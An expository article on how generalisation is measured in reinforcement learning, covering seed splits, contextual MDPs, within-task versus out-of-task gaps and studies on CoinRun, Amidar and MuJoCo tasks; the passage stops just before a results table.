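# Measuring within-task and out-of-task generalisation in reinforcement learning

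## What does it mean for a trained agent to generalise?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to take sequences of actions that earn reward. An agent generalises when what it learned in training still works in conditions it did not train in, such as a new level of a game or a robot whose joints have more friction than the simulated ones. For most of the field's history, researchers tested agents in the same environment they had used for training, so the scores could not show whether an agent had learned a skill or memorised a routine. To measure generalisation, researchers have to specify exactly what varies between training and testing, and whether they are testing the finished agent or the procedure that produced it.

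### A cart and a pole

A common teaching example is a cart that runs along a track with a pole hinged on top. In the version described on Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page, the agent receives the *state* at every step as four numbers: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. The agent has two possible *actions*, pushing the cart left or right, and it gets a *reward* of 1 for every step. Each attempt, or *episode*, begins with all four numbers at random values between −0.05 and 0.05. It ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The *return* is the sum of the rewards, which here equals the number of steps in the episode.

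A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for each state. The sample code in Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* guide runs an episode with a very crude policy, which picks a random action at every step. Training produces a better policy, now usually a neural network whose weights the learning algorithm adjusts to raise the expected return. Algorithms often work with a discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) calculates that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent has an incentive to reach rewards sooner. Most published scores, however, are undiscounted sums of rewards.

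All this makes up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and usually a discount factor. "Markov" means that the present state and action are enough to predict what comes next. The cart's four numbers meet that condition, but a single photograph of the cart does not because it leaves out the speeds. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) faced the same problem in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* when they trained agents on screen images of Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, so they gave the agents several consecutive screens at once.

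An agent that learns by balancing the pole itself learns *online*, and its policy for each new episode comes from the episodes before it. An *offline* algorithm learns from a fixed set of episodes recorded under some other policy and cannot collect more. *Learning Upper Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL* (2025) makes the same distinction. Older papers use "batch" to mean offline. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) avoids the word, with good reason, since many online methods also work in batches. They collect some data, update the policy, and then collect new data. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an online method common in this literature, works this way. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, it collected 2,048 steps between updates.

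The *sample complexity* of an online method is the number of environment steps it needs to reach a given level of performance, and this number can be large. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) train by default for 200 million steps on each of the 16 small video games in their Procgen benchmark. Q-learning, a classic algorithm, provably finds the best policy if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, a condition that *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) restates. No agent can do that even for the cart and pole, whose state is four continuous numbers. The agent has to apply what it learned in the states it visited to nearby states. Murphy distinguishes this generalisation across states within one environment from generalisation across environments. An ordinary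 learning curve already reflects generalisation across states, but it doesn't show how the agent would perform in other environments.

Simulators usually generate other environments from a random seed, the number that starts their random-number generator. The same seed always produces the same values. In the cart example, the seed sets the starting position, so an agent trained on one seed always starts from the same place and would get full marks by repeating a memorised sequence of 500 pushes. If the agent repeated that sequence from a slightly different position, the pole would very likely fall. Most simulators have no other source of noise, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that memorisation is inevitable with a fixed seed and enough data.

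In a procedurally generated game, an algorithm builds the levels instead of a human designer. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2018) introduced CoinRun, a procedurally generated platform game in which a character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. A seed determines the whole level, and there are 2³² seeds, about 4.3 billion.

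### The measure that supervised learning already had

In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, the question of generalisation has had a standard form for a long time. One withholds some of the examples, trains on the rest, and compares:

E_G = (mean loss on the M test examples) − (mean loss on the N training examples)

The loss measures how wrong a prediction is, and both sets come from the same distribution. Ideally the first term would be the expected loss over that whole distribution, but nobody has access to it, so we estimate the expected loss from the withheld examples. A large E_G is called overfitting. Deep networks can overfit even when the training labels are assigned at random, by memorising the label of each example.

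Reinforcement learning went without a fixed test set, and in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues explained why. Evaluators cannot give an agent one because the agent's own actions determine what data it gets. With a simulator, they also seem not to need one, because they can run fresh episodes whenever they like. Whiteson and colleagues therefore wrote that a policy overfitting its data was "typically not a concern". But fresh episodes test a policy on new situations only if the simulator generates them. If a game has one fixed set of levels, a fresh episode repeats one of those levels.

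*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that popular benchmarks, such as Atari games and the robot simulations of the physics engine MuJoCo, score a policy on exactly the environment it trained in. Regularisation, the family of techniques that supervised learning uses against overfitting, was rare in deep reinforcement learning, probably because, as the CoinRun paper suggests, it brings no visible benefit when the training and test sets are the same.

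An experiment on Procgen shows how badly training scores can mislead. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, roughly as in Atari games. Each episode began at level one, success led to the next level, and any failure ended the episode. In most of the games the agents became competent at the first several levels, and the training curves looked like progress. When the experimenters then put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Nobody could have seen this from the training scores alone. The case is extreme, because the agents rarely got past the twentieth level and so trained on very few levels.

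### Contexts

Holding levels out requires a way to describe many environments at once, usually the *contextual Markov decision process*. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced it with website visitors and patients in mind. A visitor's age, location and device affect how they respond to a page, and a diabetic's age and gender affect how their blood sugar moves. The context consists of factors like these, which stay constant throughout the visit or the measurement. Formally, there is a set of contexts C and a function that maps each context c to an MDP, M(c), with its own transition probabilities, rewards and starting distribution. The MDPs share only their states and actions. The environment picks a context at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the episode ends.

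Why not simply add the context to the state, as a fifth number beside the cart's four? Hallak and colleagues object that no action ever leads from one context to another, so the enlarged process falls apart into unconnected pieces and the model loses some of its power to generalise. Kirk and colleagues do add it, for formal convenience, with a rule that gives probability zero to any change of context within an episode. Not much hangs on that choice. What matters more for measurement is that they also put a probability distribution p(c) on the contexts, where the 2015 paper had left the selection open, even to an adversary. With a distribution there is an average to take, and the score of a policy π becomes

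R(π) = E over c ~ p(c) of [expected return of π in M(c)]

One can compute this score over any subset of the contexts, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. One subset can then serve as the training set and another as the test set. The difference between their scores corresponds to E_G, with the order of subtraction reversed because higher returns are better, whereas higher losses are worse.

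Each context determines one *instance*, a fully specified environment. In Procgen, the context is the level seed. In the robot experiments of *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is a multiplier on two physical parameters of a simulated machine, such as an inverted pendulum. The agents train only at the default multiplier of 1, and the validation settings range from 0.1 to 3. Procgen tests within-task generalisation, because its test levels come from the same generator as its training levels. Changing the physics after training at a single setting is closer to what Zhang and colleagues call out-of-task generalisation.

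Not every seed is a context. If random gusts hit the cart during an episode, Kirk and colleagues treat the seed that generates them as ordinary noise, because nobody controls it outside a simulator. It also matters whether the agent can tell which context it is in. A CoinRun level is visible on the screen, but the length of the pole is not among the four numbers the cart's agent observes. The agent could only infer the length from how the pole moves, which requires a policy with some memory of earlier steps.

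### Testing a policy and testing a method

The scores above measure a trained policy through *zero-shot* testing, in which the policy runs with frozen weights on instances that were not used in training. An older line of work evaluates the learning method instead, which learns from scratch on each test instance.

*Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2009) uses Mountain Car to argue for testing agents on a distribution of problems. In this benchmark, an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. Researchers have known the optimal policy for years, so a "learning algorithm" could simply play it from the first episode, and no algorithm that really learns could do better. A designer who spends weeks tuning learning rates and state representations on a simulator also builds in knowledge of the benchmark, but more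 gradually. The paper's remedy, which the same group had devised for the 2008 RL Competition, is a *generalized domain*, which consists of a set of problems Θ and a probability distribution P over it. Each run draws a new problem from P, the method learns on it, and the final score is the average over runs. In the competition's helicopter event, each trial had its own wind velocity, unknown to the agent, which had to adapt while hovering.

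An algorithm shows what the 2011 paper calls *evaluation overfitting* when it does well in an evaluation but not across the conditions the evaluation is meant to represent, its target distribution. Data overfitting, the familiar kind, is a defect in the learned function, such as a classifier or policy that fits its sample and little else. Environment overfitting is a defect in the learning algorithm, whose settings suit one benchmark. On this account, specialisation is a fault only when it is too narrow for the target distribution. For example, a controller overfits if it is designed only for the wind in the test, but not if it is designed for the whole range of likely winds.

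A small experiment shows what method evaluation can detect. Tile coding divides the range of each state variable into cells and learns a value for each cell, so the designer must specify the range beforehand. Whiteson and colleagues wrote a version that finds the range as it learns. This ability gives no advantage on a single benchmark, because the designer can look the range up. So they built randomised versions of three benchmarks, with observations rescaled, shifted and inverted differently in each instance. They compared the adaptive version with one that used a single very wide range and with a "cheater" that was given the right range every time. For each version, they chose the best of 3,024 configurations on 25 tuning instances and ran it on 100 new ones. The adaptive version beat the wide-range one on all three benchmarks and roughly matched the cheater. They acknowledge that they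 designed the set-up to favour adaptation, so the result is evidence about the evaluation but not much about tile coding.

They also noticed that averaging scores over instances can mislead, because the scale of rewards is arbitrary and the instance with the largest numbers dominates the mean. Mountain Car, for example, gives a reward of −1 per step but could just as well give −1,000. Instead, they count how often one agent outscores another on the same instance. When they pooled the three benchmarks and compared configurations of the adaptive version, the one with the best average did significantly worse by this count than the one that won most pairwise comparisons.

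A method can score well while the policies it produces score badly, and vice versa. For example, a method may learn quickly on every instance but produce policies that are useless on the next one, while a frozen policy may handle thousands of unseen levels even though the method needed 200 million steps to train it. Whiteson and colleagues held that, degenerate cases aside, no fixed policy does well across a generalized domain. This is plausible for domains like theirs, because when the observations flip sign from one instance to the next, the same four numbers require pushes in opposite directions. In CoinRun, however, Cobbe and colleagues report that their algorithms learn a near-optimal policy for all levels, given enough levels and enough time. Zero-shot testing is therefore fair only where the agent can work out from its observations, within the episode, what the instance requires.

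Some evaluations measure a mix of what the policy has already learned and how fast the method learns. The Sonic benchmark, which preceded CoinRun, allowed unlimited training on its training levels and then up to a million steps of further training at test time. Any score that adds up reward during learning, as in the generalized domains, also mixes the two.

It also matters who knows the distribution. In what the 2011 paper calls an open methodology, designers may sample from it freely. This protects against tuning to one instance, but not against tuning to a distribution that only approximates the real target. A secret distribution would be safer, but it needs a trusted third party, which is feasible for a competition but hardly for comparisons over many years. A distribution over distributions would avoid the need for secrecy, but might require too many trials. Procgen is open in this sense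 because its code is public. *Building2Building* (2026) lists it among the main benchmarks for generalisation in reinforcement learning and warns that repeated evaluation on the same benchmarks may lead researchers to overfit to them. Held-out levels do not prevent researchers from selecting, over the years, methods that happen to suit Procgen's sixteen games.

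## Where does one task end and another begin?

Zhang and colleagues list three situations in which a simulator can test generalisation. In the first, the training data is small relative to the complexity of the simulator, so the agent has encountered only part of what the simulator can produce. In the second, the experimenter varies the random seed, which changes the starting states or the transitions. In the third, the experimenter draws the simulator itself from a random distribution, varying the distribution of starting states, the transition function or the reward function. Zhang and colleagues count the first two as *within-task* generalisation and the third as *out-of-task* generalisation, or transfer.

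On their definition, an agent generalises within a task if a policy trained on some trajectories performs well on others from the same simulator, and out of the task if a policy trained on one setting of the simulator performs well on another. They take the formula for the within-task generalisation gap from supervised learning, subtracting the mean return over the test seeds from the mean return over the training seeds.

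"Same simulator" and "another setting" sound easy to tell apart. The trouble is that starting states turn up on both sides.

### Starting states on both sides of the line

Thrower is a MuJoCo simulation in which the agent tries to throw a ball into a goal box. In the within-task experiments, Zhang and colleagues train on a few seeds and test on 100 others, each of which gives a new starting state from the usual range. In the out-of-task experiments, they multiply the starting state by a factor m, so that the test range includes the training range and extends beyond it. Whether a new starting state counts as within-task or out-of-task therefore depends on which range it is drawn from.

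But a draw from the wider range can land inside the old one. If we multiplied one of the cart's four starting numbers by 5, its range would grow from ±0.05 to ±0.25, and one draw in five would still fall within ±0.05. We can't tell from such a state alone which kind of generalisation it tests, because that depends on the distribution it came from.

The goal box raises the same problem for rewards. Its position in Thrower depends on the seed, and a new position changes which throws earn reward. This could count as a new reward function, which is the third case, or as a new starting state, which is the second. Zhang and colleagues treat the goal as part of the starting state.

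A *task* is a family of instances together with a declared distribution from which the training instances come. Performance on held-out instances from that distribution measures within-task generalisation, and performance on instances from any other distribution measures out-of-task generalisation. The experimenter can therefore move the boundary between tasks without changing the simulator or the test. For example, a test with a wider range of starting states than the training distribution is out-of-task, but it becomes within-task if the agent is trained on that wider range.

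The definition also splits Zhang and colleagues' third case in two. Suppose each simulator has its own friction, and the training and test frictions are both drawn at random from one declared range. The test is then within-task, although the agent faces dynamics it has never encountered. It is out-of-task only if the test frictions come from outside that range.

*On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) separates *intrinsic* error, which arises from the finite sample of training episodes, from *external* error, which arises when the environment's distribution shifts. It puts CoinRun mostly under external error, even though the training and test levels come from the same generator, probably because it treats the training levels as a distribution of their own. An agent that trains on a few hundred fixed levels does sample only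 from those levels, and the full set of levels is then a different distribution. If the declared distribution is the generator, the training levels are a finite sample from it, and the test is within-task. Both descriptions are accurate, but declaring the generator keeps the parallel with supervised learning, where the training and test sets are treated as samples from the same distribution.

The term "out-of-task" also doesn't measure how severe a change is. With 100 training seeds, Zhang and colleagues' agents averaged −49.68 on Thrower at the usual starting range. A multiplier of 5 made no real difference (−49.24), while a multiplier of 100 lowered the average by about nine points, to −58.85.

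Other papers use the word "task" differently. In *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), the task is the goal, such as grasping a cup, and it stays the same when the friction or visual textures change. In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each randomly generated grid is a task. Training fixes a difficulty parameter at 0.35, and the out-of-distribution tests use transposed grids at a range of difficulties. For language-model agents, *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) distinguishes unseen tasks in a training environment from tasks in other environments.

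### When a seed is only noise

If experimenters declare where the boundary between tasks lies, they might be able to put it anywhere. Random noise, such as the gusts that hit the cart, is a good test of this. Each gust seed fixes the sequence of gusts and so gives a deterministic instance, and an experimenter could hold some seeds back, as with game levels. However, Kirk and colleagues do not count such seeds as contexts.

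I think this is better understood as a declaration about training than as a ruling on what a seed is, whatever the experimenter declares. If the experimenter freezes ten gust sequences, the agent can memorise them, and testing on new seeds would expose the memorisation. If the experimenter draws new gusts for every episode, there is no finite set to memorise and nothing to hold out. The simulator is the same in both cases, but only the first has a measurable within-task gap that comes from the gusts.

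Irpan and Song (2019) also write, in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, that the line between randomness within one environment and randomness that makes two environments different "may be subjective". A policy may learn a few seeds of a noisy environment but fail on the rest, or handle every seed but fail in a similar environment. They regard both as valid generalisation problems.

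Still, the declared task distribution has to match what happened in training. If an agent trains on only ten fixed gust sequences, its training score is not a valid estimate of its performance across all gusts, even if the declared distribution covers them.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

When the context is a set of physical quantities, one can describe more precisely how a test instance relates to the training instances. Kirk and colleagues use the example of friction and gravity. During training, one of the two varies between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. On a chart with one quantity on each axis, the training contexts form two sides of a square. The agent never experiences low friction and low gravity together in training.

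| Test values (friction, gravity) | Kind of test | Side of the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) or (1, 1) | Full interpolation: the pair occurs in training | Within-task, if the test draws follow the training distribution |
| (0.5, 0.5) or (0.5, 0.9) | Combinatorial interpolation: each value occurs in training, but never the pair | Out-of-task |
| (0.2, 0.5) or (1.1, 1.5) | Extrapolation: at least one value lies outside its training range | Out-of-task |

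Kirk and colleagues also describe combinatorial interpolation geometrically, as the region inside the convex hull of the training contexts (the smallest convex shape that contains them). Their own example doesn't fit this description. The hull of the two sides is a triangle in which friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5, but their two test pairs add up to 1 and 1.4, so both fall outside it. The example does fit the description in the table, where the values are familiar separately but not together.

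The condition in the first row matters. Suppose an agent trains on poles of many lengths, most of them short, and the test uses the same lengths, most of them long. The agent has trained on every length in the test, but the distribution has changed, and the average return may fall simply because long poles are now more common. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) uses "out-of-distribution" only when the training and test distributions have different supports, meaning they give positive probability to different sets of contexts. The test in this example is not out-of-distribution in that sense, but it is out-of-task by the definition of a task given above, so the experimenter should report it separately from the held-out score.

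A test that interpolates between training values can still be out-of-task. If training uses frictions from 0.1 to 0.3 and from 0.7 to 0.9, a test at 0.5 lies between those ranges, but training would never have produced it. *Learning to Adapt* (2026) trains a quadrotor policy on a few basic tasks, each a polynomial, and its "in-distribution" tests use weighted combinations of them. The training distribution covers only the basic tasks, so the combinations are out-of-task in the sense used here. The weights must add up to 1 but can be negative, so some combinations also lie outside the convex hull of the basic tasks.

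Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation along an ordered quantity to be the easiest of these tests and extrapolation to an unseen category, such as a new kind of object, to be the hardest. They see no reason to expect standard methods to act correctly on entirely unseen values. None of these labels applies to a benchmark such as Procgen, whose contexts are seeds, because its level numbers have no meaningful order.

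The choice of setting to change can matter as much as the size of the change. In *Contextualize Me*, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to control a single swinging pole in the default version of Pendulum. They then tested it with one setting at a time scaled to between 0.1 and 2.2 times its default. The agent did about equally well for every scaling of the maximum starting angle and maximum starting velocity, but badly for several values of gravity, pole length, maximum speed and the simulator's time step. All these tests are out-of-task, even those that only narrowed the range of starting angles. Averaging over them would hide that changing the dynamics hurt performance far more than changing the starting conditions.

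### States the agent could not have reached

Contexts describe instances, but an agent's experience also depends on where its policy takes it. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that held-out sets suit an agent that shapes its own training data. They divide the states instead:

- *On-policy* states are those the agent encounters, with more than some small probability, when it follows its learned policy from the usual start.
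- *Off-policy* states are those that some other policy could reach from that start, but this agent's policy does not.
- *Unreachable* states are valid states of the environment that no policy can reach from that start.

To perform well on each group, the agent must accurately estimate the return it will obtain, and that return must be close to the best possible. Witty and colleagues call success on the three groups repetition, interpolation and extrapolation. The last two terms have a different meaning here than in the friction and gravity example.

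Witty and colleagues use a small grid in which every move goes rightwards to show why it is useful to test an agent on states it could never reach. An agent that stores a separate value for each square could eventually visit every reachable square and act perfectly on all of them. It would pass the first two tests without generalising, because nothing it learns about one square carries over to another. Only a test on the unreachable squares would show that it had not generalised.

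Witty and colleagues' main experiment uses Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves along the lines of a grid and earns reward the first time it crosses each line segment, while five enemies patrol the board. They wrote their own version of the game that let them alter the board before play, and trained deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each action from the screen. The agents started every training episode from the same position. In one demonstration, the experimenters filled in a single segment before play. This left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell by an order of magnitude.

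The full study made five kinds of change: adding a segment, filling between one and four segments, shifting one enemy along its path, removing between one and four enemies, and starting the player somewhere else. Filled segments and new starting positions reduced performance the most. The agent mostly stood still, and often had not crossed a single segment when the episode ended. It also overestimated its future reward in the off-policy and unreachable states, whereas in the unaltered game its errors were small and roughly balanced around zero.

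A low score could mean that the altered game was simply harder, so Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent on each kind of change. These agents reached 94 percent of the baseline agent's reward with an added segment, 90 percent with a new starting position, 77 percent with filled segments and 74 percent with a shifted enemy, but only 14 percent with enemies removed. A low score with enemies removed is therefore weak evidence about generalisation, since even an agent trained on that change scored badly. Difficulty does not explain low scores with filled segments or new starting positions.

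If the declared distribution has one fixed start, the altered boards are out-of-task. So are tests that begin from an off-policy state, such as a position from a human player's game, even though the agent could have reached that position by itself. The division by states shows whether the agent could have practised the situation under the original rules, which the boundary between tasks does not show. Unlike the declared distribution, this division shifts whenever the agent's policy changes.

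Changing the training data also helped. Agents that took 50 random actions at the start of each training episode scored almost twice as high as the baseline agent, both from human starting positions and on all five kinds of altered board. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in Atari games other than Amidar. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, they report large performance drops on simplified versions of the games that most humans can handle.

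### When no single policy can succeed

A drop in return is evidence of poor generalisation only if a better policy could have avoided it. Under Irpan and Song's *principle of unchanged optimality*, a benchmark should therefore have a single policy that is optimal on every training and test instance. This is rarely a problem in supervised learning, because the correct label for a picture of a dog is the same in the training and test sets. CoinRun's varied textures also satisfy the principle, since the best move does not depend on the background.

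In many MuJoCo simulations, the agent observes only the positions and velocities of a robot's joints. Gravity affects how those velocities change, but the agent cannot see that change in a single observation. If low and high gravity call for different actions in the same observed state, a policy that reacts only to the current observation will be wrong under at least one of the two gravity settings.

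Benjamins and colleagues give an even simpler case, with three states and two actions. In one instance, the first action leads to a reward of 10. In another, the same action leads to a reward of 1, and the agent should choose the second action. A policy trained on the first instance that cannot tell the two apart scores 10 in the first and 1 in the second. No training on the first instance could have removed this gap of 9, though it looks like severe overfitting. Benjamins and colleagues prove that, in general, a policy optimal in every context is guaranteed to exist only if the policy receives the context as an input.

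One remedy is to add the gravity value to the observation. Another is to give the policy a memory, as for a pole of unknown length. Memory is only a partial remedy if the correct first action depends on gravity, because the agent has to take that action before it has any evidence about gravity.

Access to the context doesn't guarantee better results in practice. Benjamins and colleagues found that a simulated walker learned faster and scored higher when it could observe the viscosity of its surroundings, but on Pendulum, observing the pole length made no meaningful difference to mean performance. The principle concerns what a policy could achieve, and a learning algorithm may fall short of that for other reasons.

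The principle also supports Kirk and colleagues' treatment of noise. If a seed sets only the starting state, the policy that is optimal in the original environment is optimal for every seed. This no longer holds if the seed also fixes the gusts, because the best policy for one seed pushes the cart before the gust arrives, and the same push is a mistake on another seed. If a test treated every gust sequence as a separate instance, an agent would have to foresee the gusts to act optimally, which no agent could do.

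Irpan and Song allow that a benchmark can break the principle and still be useful. Some policy always has the highest average return across instances, and that may be enough for someone who wants a robust controller. But the experimenter then needs a fair comparison. An agent trained separately on the changed instance, as in the Amidar study, shows that the instance is solvable, but not that one policy could solve both instances. In Amidar that seems a safe assumption because the filled segments are visible on the screen. When gravity is hidden, agents trained separately on each instance could both do well even though no single policy that reacts only to the current observation could match them.

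### Adding the two gaps

Let T be a policy's mean return on its training instances, H its mean return on held-out instances of the same task, and C its mean return on instances of a changed task. The within-task gap is T − H and the out-of-task gap is H − C. The held-out score cancels when one adds them:

T − C = (T − H) + (H − C)

In an invented example, a cart-and-pole agent averages 480 steps on its training seeds, 450 on new seeds and 300 on new seeds with a longer pole. The total drop is 180 steps, of which 30 is the within-task gap and 150 the out-of-task gap. A second invented agent averages 480, 330 and 300 in the same conditions. Its total drop is also 180, but its within-task gap is 150 and its out-of-task gap is 30. The obvious thing to try for the second agent is more training seeds, whereas the first probably needs practice with other poles.

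Wang and colleagues published a similar decomposition into intrinsic and external error. They take absolute values, so their two parts add up to an upper bound on the total. Keeping the signs makes the sum exact, but one part can then cancel the other. If a third invented agent averaged 480, 400 and 470, the total drop would be only 10 despite a within-task gap of 80, because the changed task happened to be easier.

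The identity holds for any three numbers, so it cannot show that an experimenter chose the right H. That depends on the experimenter declaring the training distribution (which quantities vary, over what ranges and with what probabilities) and how many instances the agent trained on. Ranges alone are not enough, as the example of the poles of familiar lengths showed. The experimenter also has to say which random choices stayed fixed for each instance and which changed with every episode.

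For the changed task, the declaration should specify whether starting states, dynamics, rewards or observations differ, and by how much. It should also specify whether the test values lie between the training values, recombine them or go beyond them. Readers also need to know what the agent can observe about the context and whether its policy has a memory, so that they can judge whether any single policy could have succeeded. Experimenters should measure T, H and C with the same frozen policy and return scale, and report all three. Without H, readers cannot tell how much of the drop was already present on the original task.

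## How is performance on unseen instances of one task measured?

In a simulator, the easiest way to hold out instances of a task is to divide the random seeds between training and testing. Two groups proposed this at about the same time. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) used grid mazes in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, while Zhang, Ballas and Pineau worked mainly with continuous control.

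### Splitting the seeds

Let G(s) be the return of a trained policy in an episode that starts from state s. Zhang and colleagues define the gap as

gap = (1/N) Σ G(training start i) − (1/M) Σ G(test start j)

Here N is the number of training seeds, M is the number of test seeds, and each sum runs over all the starts in its set. This is T − H for instances that differ only in their seed. The measurement takes five steps:

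1. Choose N seeds for training and set aside M others for testing. Zhang and colleagues always used M = 100.
2. Train the agent online for a set number of episodes or steps, beginning every episode from one of the N training seeds.
3. Freeze the policy and run it from the training seeds and from the test seeds, with the same reward function.
4. Average the returns over each set and subtract the test average from the training average.
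5. Repeat the whole procedure with fresh training runs, and then with other values of N. Zhang and colleagues averaged five runs for each setting and raised N from 1 to 100.

Restricting N limits the number of starts but not the amount of data. Acrobot allows three actions at every step, so there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible action sequences for the first ten steps from a single start. An agent with one training seed can therefore encounter many states, even though every training episode begins from the same start.

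A small N also makes the gap noisy. At N = 1, the training average is the return from one starting state, which may happen to be easy or hard, so part of the gap can be due to chance. A PPO policy outputs action probabilities, so in step 3 the experimenter also has to decide whether the frozen policy samples its actions or always takes the most probable one. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) discusses this choice together with random floors.

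### From one seed to a hundred

Zhang and colleagues used Double DQN, a variant of the deep Q-network, for Acrobot and Cartpole. On Acrobot, agents trained on few seeds overfitted, whether they observed six numbers describing the joints or images of the screen. About ten seeds were enough for good generalisation. On Cartpole, the agents clearly overfitted when they observed the screen, but not when they observed the usual four numbers.

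Zhang and colleagues' Cartpole agents that learned from pixels may have overfitted to their training starts, but they had also barely learned to balance the pole. In the paper's tests of robustness to noise, with the noise set to zero, these agents kept the pole up for only 16 to 23 steps on average, however many seeds they had trained on. Agents that observed the four state variables lasted 90 to 146 steps.

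For the MuJoCo simulations, Zhang and colleagues switched to PPO. In Reacher, where a two-link arm has to touch a goal point, the agents generalised well even with few training seeds. The effect of extra seeds was clearer in Thrower, where the average return on 100 test seeds rose from −101.09 with one training seed to −74.59 with two and −52.77 with five. It changed little after that, with −53.67 for ten seeds and −49.68 for a hundred.

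One experiment tested whether a harder task needs more training seeds, using a version of Thrower with five goal boxes in random places and an extra number in the observation that identifies the right one. Throwing the ball into any other box earns nothing. Agents trained on 100 seeds still had a generalisation gap. With one training seed, the return on the test seeds improved a little and then fell as training continued, so the size of the gap also depended on when training stopped.

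All these simulations have simple, regular starting conditions. To get less regular ones, Zhang and colleagues turned two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (photographs of ten kinds of object), into reinforcement learning tasks. The agent starts at the centre of a masked image. Each move uncovers a small square, and the agent then guesses what the image shows. A correct guess ends the episode with a reward of 1, and the agent fails if it has not guessed correctly within 100 steps. Each image counts as one seed.

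A gap remained even with 10,000 training images, and it was larger than for a baseline that received the whole image. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the many partly masked forms in which a single image can appear. But it is hard to say how much of the gap is a failure of recognition. A wrong answer does not end the episode, so an agent guessing at random among ten classes would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries. An agent that fails has probably settled on a wrong answer and kept repeating it.

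The last of these experiments tested the idea that an agent becomes more robust if it learns a model of its environment. Zhang and colleagues gave the networks two extra outputs, which predicted the next state and the reward. A gap appeared on Reacher, where there had been none, and the gap on Thrower grew. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when seeds are few, a learned model compounds the biases already in the data. The effect on test scores was not uniformly bad, since on Cartpole from pixels the agents with the extra outputs lasted 25 to 35 steps. Zhang and colleagues do not describe using the predictions for planning, so the result is weak evidence about agents that plan with a learned model.

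### Random rewards as a test for memorisation

Random labels reveal memorisation in supervised learning, but reinforcement learning has no labels to scramble, so Zhang and colleagues scrambled the reward.

The experimenters divide the range of one state variable into k equal bins, with k = 3 in the main experiments. The variable is the pole's angle in Cartpole and the first link's angle in Reacher. Each bin gets a multiplier β, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. With probability p, they multiply the reward in that bin by β, and otherwise they leave it unchanged. The multipliers are fixed for each seed but differ between seeds. In Cartpole, they train the agent on the altered reward and then score it on the original one.

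With one training seed, the altered reward is perfectly consistent, and an agent can learn it as if it were real. With many seeds, the alterations tend to cancel out. The average value of β is 0, so the average multiplier across seeds is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p

At p = 0.5, the true reward signal is half as strong for a policy that cannot tell the seeds apart. At p = 1, none of the true reward remains, and a policy can do well in training only by memorising a separate pattern for each seed.

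The results fit this account. On Cartpole, agents with one seed learned the random reward, most visibly at p = 0.5 and p = 1. Agents with 100 seeds followed the true reward until p reached 1, where their performance collapsed. Results on Thrower were similar, but varied much more between runs with only one seed. On MNIST with random labels, a larger network memorised all 10,000 training images, while its test performance fell as p rose.

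Cartpole is a weak case for this test, as Zhang and colleagues point out in a footnote. Its true reward is 1 for every step, so any policy that finds some positive reward and keeps the episode going to collect more will also do well on the original task. With three bins and p = 1, the chance that all three multipliers are negative is one in eight. For the other seven seeds in eight, keeping the pole up within some range of angles earns positive reward. An agent could therefore memorise a meaningless reward and still get a good score, and the experimenter would have no sign of it. The test is more informative when succeeding under the random reward takes different behaviour from succeeding under the real one.

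Even then, it is better at showing whether memorisation happens than at measuring how much. Zhang and colleagues warn against comparing Thrower scores across values of p, because the multipliers also change the reward a random policy would get.

### Game levels as instances

A seed that shifts a pole by a few hundredths of a unit is a mild test, but agents need many more seeds when each one determines a whole game level. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports that policies trained on one level of a version of Zelda scored close to the maximum on that level but often did worse than a random policy on test levels. Training on four levels made only a marginal difference.

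Cobbe and colleagues used CoinRun to run a systematic version of this experiment. They trained eight agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on an unlimited supply, each for 256 million steps. They averaged each agent's performance over 10,000 episodes on training levels and 10,000 on test levels, with no further learning. They repeated the experiment five times with newly generated training sets, which reduces the risk that an unusually easy set distorts the result.

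They also compared two networks. Nature-CNN has three convolutional layers, which detect visual features, while IMPALA-CNN is deeper. Since the coin is the only source of reward, the scores are the percentage of levels solved:

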